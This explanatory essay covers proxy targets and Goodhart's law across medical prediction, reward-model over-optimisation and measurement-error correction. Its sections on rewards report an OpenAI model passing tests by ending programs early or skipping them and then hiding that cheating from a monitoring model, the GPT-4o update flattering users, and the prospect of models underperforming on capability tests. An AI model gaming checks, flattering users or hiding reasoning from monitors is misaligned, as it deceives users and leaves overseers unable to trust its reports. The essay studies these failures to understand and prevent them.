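| Confounding | Something unrecorded affects both the decision and the outcome | Social workers investigate when a caller sounds frightened, and those children are in more danger anyway, so investigations seem to cause harm |

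Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise only when the decision influences the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it, as is true of most decisions people want a model to inform.

A model can underestimate the risk for people an intervention has helped, because their recorded outcomes include its effect. Suppose a school wants to predict which students would fail a course without tutoring. Among students with poor attendance, 60% would fail without it, but the school tutors all of them and only 20% fail. Among students with average attendance, who get no tutoring, 30% fail. A model trained on these results would rate the average attenders as the greater risk. If the school followed it, the school would move tutors away from the students who needed them most.

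Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of a model. Of these, 66 simplified the setting by treating the proxy as the true target, giving the person and the model the same facts, and assuming that decisions did not affect outcomes. Such experiments can show whether people use a model's advice well when it concerns the right quantity, but not whether someone who ignores the advice has noticed that it concerns the wrong one.

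### Patients whom nobody tested

Selective labels can leave gaps in the data, and they can also make a model learn a relationship backwards. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this in heart disease, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by threading a thin tube into the vessels of the heart, but only in patients they already suspect of having one. They also have electrocardiograms (ECGs), cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity that reveal some kinds of disease and miss others.

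In an invented example, 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, but 100 of them have a disease that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of severe pain or a worrying blood result, and only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 300 of them have the disease. Doctors test 90% of this group, whatever else they find.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
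|---|---|---|
| Ill, among all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Ill, among those tested | 90 of 135 (67%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Ill, among those not tested | 10 of 865 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. The same pattern would appear in held-out data from tested patients. But among untested patients, whom the hospital would most like the model to check, a normal ECG is a sign of lower risk.

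Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models to predict which tested patients would get a stent or bypass. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, the same models predicted serious heart problems over the next 30 days with an AUC of 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Some of that drop could come from the change of outcome, which was needed because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. But the change is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because models trained on kinds of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, scored 0.31.

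### Targets chosen because the data were there

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, asked how unsuitable targets get into medical software in the first place. They examined ten recent papers that described tools for clinical decisions based on the free text in health records. In three, the target did not match the clinical goal, and in each case the developers had used it because it was in the dataset they had:

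- One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's guidelines. Its labels were past sorting decisions, which did not always follow the guidelines, and relabelling them would have taken too long.
- Another was meant to catch depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients. Its labels recorded only the depression that doctors had diagnosed.
- A third was meant to recommend the best treatment for back pain. Its labels recorded the treatment to which each patient had been referred, with no follow-up to show whether it worked.

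If the depression tool matched its labels perfectly, it would flag the patients whom doctors already diagnose and none of those they miss.

All three teams discussed the mismatch but carried on because the data still served other aims, such as saving staff time, comparing sources of data or publishing a new application. Kernahan and colleagues accept that reporting such attempts is useful to science, but object that the summaries hid the limits. For example, the back pain paper's abstract referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". The three papers came from a sample of ten, which is too small to estimate how common the problem is, and the reviewers could catch only mismatches visible in the published text.

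### Would people decide better without the model?

None of this establishes that the patients would have done better without an algorithm. Someone has to choose who gets a limited number of places, and doctors, judges and caseworkers rely on imperfect signs too. Obermeyer and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. About 1.3% of their sample actually enrolled in the programme, after doctors had seen the scores and made their own judgements. The researchers calculated who would have filled the same number of places under other rules:

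| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Even the cost model would have selected sicker patients than the actual process did, though slightly fewer of them would have been Black. The health model does better on both counts. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. But choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and by the paper's own test, the difference from the actual 19.2% could easily be due to chance.

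The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, and a doctor may have left out a very ill patient whom the programme couldn't help. The doctors also had the algorithm's scores in front of them when they made their judgements.

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, also made the case for algorithms in a New York Times essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). His earlier research had helped to show that employers discriminate when they read résumés, but it didn't identify which firms were at fault, and implicit bias training seems to have a modest effect at best. With the health algorithm, his team had already built a prototype that fixed the bias, and many health systems accepted its offer of free help. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms, with the right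 safeguards, make discrimination easier to detect and require organisations to be explicit about their trade-offs. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes an opposing camp that thinks AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions.

The argument that a bad label is easy to fix is strong for the cost algorithm, because the hospital's records already contained a better one. It is much weaker for the back pain tool, whose developers would need years of follow-up to learn which treatments worked, and weaker still for happiness. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cost algorithm's fault because they could see its training target and the health records, which they note outsiders can rarely do with commercial algorithms. Until someone finds it, a bad label affects every patient the software scores, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

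In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recommend judging whether a flawed model is better than none by comparing it with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning whatever the organisation would otherwise do. The results they collect are mixed, and accuracy on the label would not have predicted the differences. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programmes.

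The most informative evidence about the care programme would come from a trial that randomly assigned clinics to use the cost score, a health score or doctors' own referrals, with the same number of places for each. Researchers would compare emergency admissions, blood pressure and survival among all eligible patients, separately for Black and White patients. Comparing the groups' later costs would repeat the original mistake of using cost as a proxy for health.

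Where a trial is impossible, it can help that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Guerdan and colleagues cite a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) that relies on this difference. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 27 are re-arrested, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 23 are re-arrested. An algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 7 of those 10 were re-arrested, detaining all 10 would have left 80 people free and 20 re-arrests, three fewer than under the strict judge. The comparison uses only defendants whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't require guessing what detained people would have done. But it still counts re-arrests, and if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the algorithm could beat the judge by predicting whom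 the police will arrest.

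## What happens when a system is optimised to raise its proxy?

When a system is optimised to raise a proxy, the real target usually improves at first, because the two tend to rise together in ordinary cases. Further optimisation can reach cases where they don't, and the real target may then stop improving or get worse. How soon that happens depends on the proxy's errors and on what the system can do to raise its score. Researchers have measured the real target improving and then getting worse in language models trained to score highly on a model of human preferences.

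### From prediction to control

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the law that bears his name in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy. The British money supply had moved fairly predictably with interest rates and national income, so officials hoped to steer the economy by controlling it. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s, just as officials came to rely on it. Goodhart concluded that an observed pattern will usually fail "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a simpler version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

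Choosing by a proxy differs from predicting with it in two ways. First, choosing the highest-scoring cases disproportionately selects those whose errors happened to be favourable, even if the errors average zero over all cases. Second, people and machines can act to raise the proxy. Predicting wheat yields from satellite greenness doesn't change the fields, but if an agency pays farmers for greenness, it may get weeds, which are also green. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of exams, which normally reflect what students know but do so less well once the rewards are large enough to make cheating worthwhile.

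The systems in this section are optimised to raise their proxy scores. The health-cost algorithm used a proxy to select patients, but nobody was trying to increase those patients' bills.

### Why a score of 4 is worth 2

The simplest case involves selection alone. Suppose each case's proxy score P is its true value V plus an error E:

P = V + E

The score is the sum of the true value, V, and an error, E. V and E are independent, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and the same variance. Among cases that score exactly 4, V and E must have the same average, because they have identical distributions and contribute to the score in the same way. These averages add up to 4, so the expected true value is 2.

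If the variances differ, the result for bell curves is:

E[V | P] = P × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, a case that scores 4 has an expected value of only 1. But a higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing the top-scoring case is still the best policy for someone who knows nothing else. Choosing by the proxy therefore does no harm, although the chooser will be disappointed because the top score overstates the case's value.

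### Rare errors that swamp everything else

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose a program generates many designs for a part and keeps the one with the highest score. The designs' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One scorer makes errors of the kind described above. Another is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise adds 100 to 10,000 points, regardless of the design's quality.

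| Designs compared | Winner's average true value, ordinary errors | Winner's average true value, rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The scorer with rare faults is better in small searches. In large ones, some design will almost certainly trigger the fault, and the winner is whichever design received the biggest bonus from it. That winner is no better on average than a design picked at random. A held-out test on 100 designs would probably not reveal the problem, since there is a 90% chance that none of them would trigger the fault.

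Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a general version in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection.

Optimising the proxy still raises the true value if the tails of the errors thin out quickly, as a bell curve's do, and the true value has no upper limit. It also does so if the true values are just as heavy-tailed as the errors, because by the same symmetry argument each still contributes half the score on average. A simple check would rule out a design that scored 5,000 when the rest scored between −3 and 3, but a fault that produces believable scores would be harder to notice.

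### Training on predicted preferences

Chatbots are the most heavily studied case. A language model fresh from predicting the next word will continue a text, but it won't reliably answer a question helpfully. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers train on a prediction of what people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the ways in which models exploit their scores, set out the usual procedure:

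1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

The preference model usually turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

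If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Each score also combines the views of annotators who may disagree into a single number.

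In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot:

objective = average score − w × KL

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's answers have shifted. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new chatbot's answers. If training doubled the probability of half the possible answers and eliminated the rest, KL would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the kind the preference model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

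A KL penalty does not help against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one answer in a million has a fault that adds a million points to its score. If training raises this answer's frequency to 1%, the average score rises by about 10,000 points but the KL divergence is only 0.08, because the other 99% of answers are nearly as likely as before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some chatbots could score arbitrarily high while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. They also tested existing preference models and found scores consistent with light tails, so the theorem seems to describe a possible future danger more than the failures people had seen by then.

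### The first careful measurement

To find out when over-optimisation sets in, researchers would have to ask people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, and then optimised a chatbot against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

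They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and, after enough optimisation, fell. These curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

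- R is the gain in the gold score over the original chatbot.
- d is the square root of KL, so it measures distance from the original chatbot.
- α measures the initial benefit of optimisation. It is the starting slope of the best-of-n curve, and the gain at d = 1 on the reinforcement learning curve.
- β measures how quickly the benefit wears off.

Gao and colleagues estimated α and β from the data, separately for each method. For best-of-n, a little algebra puts the peak at d = α/2β, and the entire gain has gone by the time d is twice as large. For reinforcement learning, it has gone when d is e times its value at the peak, or about 2.7 times. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

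| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The gold score rose higher before it fell when the proxy model was larger or was trained on more comparisons. At any given distance from the original chatbot, the gold score was about the same with the popular KL penalty as without it, so in these experiments the penalty did little more than stop the optimisation sooner.

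The design cleanly measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data, but not the gap between the gold model and people. The gold model applies one consistent standard, whereas human annotators disagree and get tired, and a chatbot might learn to persuade them of things that aren't true. The gold and proxy models were also built alike, so they could share blind spots, and the gold score would then stay high even after people had begun to dislike the answers. On the other hand, the proxies here stayed fixed, while developers can collect new comparisons during training and update the preference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already found a similar rise and fall with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), though with far fewer measurements.

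### When stopping early provably works

If the true target rises and then falls, stopping optimisation at the peak would avoid the fall, but the peak is hard to find when nobody can observe the true target. Karwowski and colleagues used a geometric explanation of the fall to work out when stopping early is guaranteed to avoid it.

In an invented example, a tutor has ten hours to divide between exam drill and explanation. Each hour of drill adds 3 points to the student's exam score and 1 point to their knowledge, while each hour of explanation adds 1 point to the score and 2 to knowledge. The tutor starts with no hours planned and always changes the plan in the direction that raises the exam score fastest, which at first means adding three hours of drill for each hour of explanation.

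| | Drill | Explanation | Exam score | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hours in use | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Highest possible exam score | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

While there are hours to spare, the exam score and knowledge both rise. Knowledge starts to fall once the hours run out, because the only way left to raise the score is to swap explanation for drill, and each hour swapped lowers knowledge by one point.

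In reinforcement learning, the plan is a list of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Proxy and true reward correspond to directions in the space of possible plans, and the angle between them measures how much they differ. In the tutor's case it is 45 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that someone who knows the angle is at most θ can avoid any fall by stopping when

proxy gain per unit of change < sin θ × the fastest possible gain

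For the tutor, the fastest gain is √10, or 3.16 points per unit of change, so the threshold is 0.71 × 3.16 = 2.24. After the hours run out, the exam score rises by 1.41 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the tutor stops at 12.5 points of knowledge. If the tutor had known that the angle was below 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 1.08 and drill could have continued under the rule, because every target that close to the exam score would still be rising.

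Stopping early guarantees against a fall but can miss better plans. Ten hours of explanation would have produced 20 points of knowledge, but the rule never finds that plan. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle θ. If the limit is too low, the fall can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements where those are available, which requires some access to the true target.

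"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports that the true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The paper calls this effect pervasive, but it did not occur in about four out of five experiments, even when the proxy was optimised to the end. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated their proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

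On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. People may well press thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their business plan, whether or not the plan is good.

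OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The model did well in automated tests, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it gave more weight to the test and trial results. The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured approval, which the new reward had encouraged.

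The case fits Goodhart's law well, though OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. If the preference data contained even a modest preference for being agreed with, that was enough to cause the episode once training put more weight on it.

### Rewards that a program checks

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace predicted approval with an automatic check of the final answer or a set of tests for the code. These rewards don't depend on anyone's taste, and flattery doesn't raise them. Wang and colleagues accept that these rewards are objective but call them narrow. If only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same full marks as a correct derivation, so training doesn't favour the derivation.

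The clearest evidence comes from code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to pass tests without solving the problems. For example, it ended the program with a success code before all the tests had run, or told the testing software to skip them. The check still recorded what it was designed to record, but passing it no longer meant that the code worked.

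A second language model, used as a monitor, could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, where the cheating was sometimes stated explicitly. The researchers then tried penalising the first model whenever the monitor flagged cheating. Under too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The monitor's verdict had been a useful proxy for honesty, but it became less useful once it was part of the reward.

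Wang and colleagues explain such failures by what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer has many aspects, including truth, tone and safety, and a reward compresses them into one number. Answers that differ greatly in quality can then get the same score, and optimisation drifts towards those that are cheapest to produce. They sort the results by what the model exploits:

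| What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that tend to earn high scores | Longer or more flattering answers |
| Differences the score ignores | A right answer with invented reasoning |
| Weaknesses of the judge | Wording that sways a language model used as a grader |
| The surroundings of the task | Rewriting the tests |

This is a helpful way to organise the evidence, and it explains why replacing human judges with a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value. But the hypothesis is hard to test. Nearly any failure can be called compression after it happens, and the hypothesis gives no way to calculate in advance how far a particular reward can be optimised before it is exploited. Wang and colleagues describe exploitation as inevitable, but Karwowski and colleagues' experiments don't support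 a claim that strong.

### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026, a dispute began over perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before anyone had made it a target. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits to their models' capability and stay below each limit until they can monitor AI systems well enough to go beyond it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for basing such limits partly on perplexity.

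Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of text, that actually came next. It is the same as the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, and lower is better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

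Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so people can use one number to anticipate them before anyone knows what to test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models produced groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity reached about 0.76, and that further transformative abilities are expected at around 0.7. Perplexity also reflects gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. The matter seemed urgent because progress had sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

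Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's losses beside an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

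| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's other two objections concern what developers would do under a limit. One, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), is that a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. For instance, OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, so a developer might train on less code of that kind. The other is that developers would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands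 of training environments for reinforcement learning and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways of training (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

In the earlier cases, the system was optimised to raise its score. Under a limit on perplexity, developers would instead try to gain capability without changing the score. Goodhart's point still applies, because the historical link between loss and capability was observed in years when no developer had a reason to weaken it.

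Pachocki had anticipated part of this. The proposal was for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Mint's *Explained* reports four weaknesses that Pachocki listed:

- Developers use different test data, which makes comparison hard.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest value it could reach.

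The first weakness may be fixable. Microsoft ran one of its models on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer and got a directly comparable 0.819. The third weakness is Kaplan's first objection. The published figures suggest it is serious, since OpenAI's loss, as thezvi notes, barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi also questions how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower perplexity, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

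Kaplan argues convincingly against using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose that. Perplexity would still be informative as one measurement among several, particularly about the recent acceleration, and an outside inspector with access to a developer's training runs might notice deliberate manipulation. Kaplan would add tests of finished models' capabilities and of their ability to evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers could game these too, for example by training a model to do badly on a capability test. Kaplan also supports embedded auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. If the delay applied to every new model, it would not depend on a capability score that developers could game.

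## How can a proxy be tested and corrected?

Researchers can test a proxy by comparing it with other measures, and correct it by taking better measurements of a small random sample. This can produce accurate averages and group comparisons even when many individual labels are wrong. But the correction only makes the proxy agree, on average, with the better measurement, so any bias in that measurement remains. For happiness, the better measurement is a self-report.

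### What error does to a regression

Random error in an outcome doesn't bias a comparison between groups, but it makes it less precise. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, illustrate this with simulations based on a real trial, in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. With 54 women in each group and accurate blood tests, about 20% of trials would miss the effect. With noisier tests, the average estimate was still about 6.9, but 38% of trials missed the effect. The true percentage may be higher, because the noise they describe increases the standard deviation by 75%, which by the usual formula should raise it above 60%.

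Errors in one direction distort the estimated effect more if they affect one group more than the other. If the test reads 5% too high for everyone, the estimate rises only from 6.9 to 7.2. If it reads 5% too high only for the women who take iron, the estimate nearly doubles to 13.3, because 5% of a typical haemoglobin level is about 6 grams per litre. Even if the supplements did nothing, such a trial would find a statistically significant effect 48% of the time.

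Random error in a predictor does bias the result. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether happier people take fewer days off sick, and the only measure of happiness is a proxy equal to true happiness plus random error. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula for what happens to the coefficient:

measured coefficient = true coefficient × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

If the two variances are equal, the coefficient halves. Suppose each extra point of happiness prevents two sick days a year. When two people's proxy scores differ by one point, their happiness differs by only half a point on average, and the rest is error. The researcher therefore estimates that a point of happiness prevents only one sick day a year. The same fraction reduced a score of 4 to 2 in the earlier example of selecting by a proxy. About 63% of Gentzkow and Shapiro's index of newspaper slant may be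 noise, and a predictor that noisy would keep only about 37% of its true coefficient.

A researcher who knows the fraction can divide the estimated coefficient by it to recover the true one. The researcher can estimate the fraction by measuring the same people twice. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the measurements equals the fraction. In the example, the correlation would be 0.5, and dividing 1 by 0.5 gives the true coefficient of two sick days.

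But people who habitually give high numbers will do so both times. If half of the error variance comes from such habits, the two measurements correlate at 0.75 and the corrected figure is only 1.33 days. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, discuss the same problem with food diaries, where a person may misreport their diet in the same way every time. Researchers can't estimate the size of these errors from repeated diaries, so Keogh and White suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible sizes.

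Random error can create a false relationship as well as weaken a real one. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a common misconception that such error can only weaken relationships. Suppose happy people exercise more and are healthier, but exercise itself does nothing for health. A researcher who holds happiness constant will correctly find no effect of exercise. If the researcher only has a noisy proxy for happiness, the adjustment will be incomplete, and some of the effect of happiness will be wrongly attributed to exercise.

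To put numbers on this, let each point of happiness add 2 points of health, and let exercise and the proxy each equal happiness plus unrelated variation of the same variance. The regression then gives these coefficients for exercise:

| What the researcher holds constant | Apparent effect of exercise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| The proxy for happiness | 0.67 |
| Happiness itself | 0 |

In *Random measurement error*, Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018) found both underestimates and overestimates in three examples from heart disease research. They conclude that the direction of the bias can be hard to predict once an analysis holds even one other variable constant.

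### Agreement with the right things

Psychologists test a measure's construct validity partly by checking how it correlates with other measures. A measure of happiness should correlate with other measures of happiness (convergent validity), but not too closely with measures of other things, such as sociability or income (discriminant validity).

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring several traits with several methods. Suppose researchers measure happiness and sociability by questionnaire and also from people's posts. If the two happiness scores correlate at only 0.3, but the happiness and sociability scores from posts correlate at 0.7, the scores from posts mostly reflect how people post. In the comparison of tweets with the World Values Survey, the text measures similarly agreed closely with one another but only weakly with the survey.

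Correlations alone don't show how much overlap is too much. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, by Amanda Coston, offers a statistical test that compares outcomes instead of setting a limit. It requires a model to predict acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one:

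1. Choose one or more outcomes that the model may reasonably predict, and one that it should not be measuring.
2. Convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately, using people who are not part of the test.
3. Calculate the loss for each person on each outcome, and rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
4. Pass the model if the unacceptable outcome tends to rank worse than it would by chance.

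If only one outcome is acceptable, the test compares the two losses directly. Passing is evidence that the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better, but failing is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the best-predicted outcome for only 2.4% of students, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted for 91%. A version trained to conceal race also failed.

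However, the make-up of the data alone could produce this result. The dataset records 93% of the students as white, so a model with no information about individual students can give everyone a 93% probability of being white. Its logarithmic loss is then only 0.07 on each white student. For above-median grades, its best guess is a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69. A score made of random numbers would therefore fail on race, and it would probably pass on gender, which is more evenly split. The second step doesn't stop such differences from affecting the comparison, although it is meant to. A fairer test would measure how much the model improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

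The original model is still worrying because its AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The failure of the version trained to conceal race is harder to interpret, because its score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

A second application used COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The test could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. It also could not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, though the p-value of 0.0255 was just above the 0.025 threshold. Coston points out that passing the test would not have validated the score, because re-arrest may still be a poor proxy for crime.

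### Correcting an average with a small sample

These tests can reveal a fault but don't measure its size. To estimate that, researchers need better measurements of at least some cases. Suppose a model labels 40% of 10,000 texts as positive. Researchers choose 200 of the texts at random and code them by hand. The model labels 80 of these as positive and the human coders label 64, so the human rate is 8 percentage points lower. Subtracting 8 points from the model's overall figure gives a corrected estimate of 32%.

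Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to medians, regression coefficients and many other statistics, and showed how to calculate the uncertainty. For an average, the variance of the corrected estimate has two parts:

variance = var(model − human) / 200 + var(model) / 10,000

The first part comes from estimating the correction with only 200 texts. The second comes from having only 10,000 machine-labelled texts, and it disappears if those are the only texts the researchers care about. Suppose the model wrongly said "positive" for 24 of the 200 texts and wrongly said "negative" for 8. The first part is then 0.00077 and the second is 0.00002, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand-coded sample. The results are:

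| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the model's labels as correct | 40% | 39% to 41% |
| Using only the 200 hand-coded texts | 32% | 25.5% to 38.5% |
| Correcting the model with the 200 texts | 32% | 26.5% to 37.5% |

The narrowest interval is the wrong one. Labelling a million texts by machine would barely narrow the corrected interval, but coding 800 by hand would reduce its margin of error from 5.5 points to 2.9.

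The gain over hand-coding alone is modest here because the model produces both false positives and false negatives. If it had made only 16 mistakes, all false positives, the correction would still be 8 points but the margin would be 3.9. A model with a large, consistent bias can therefore be more useful than one with a small average bias and many scattered errors.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data with known answers. To show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared, they needed 21 gold-standard labels with satellite-based predictions and 35 without. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels instead of 449. For a question about gene expression, the reduction was smaller, from 900 to 764. In every application, the confidence interval computed by treating predictions as correct missed the true value.

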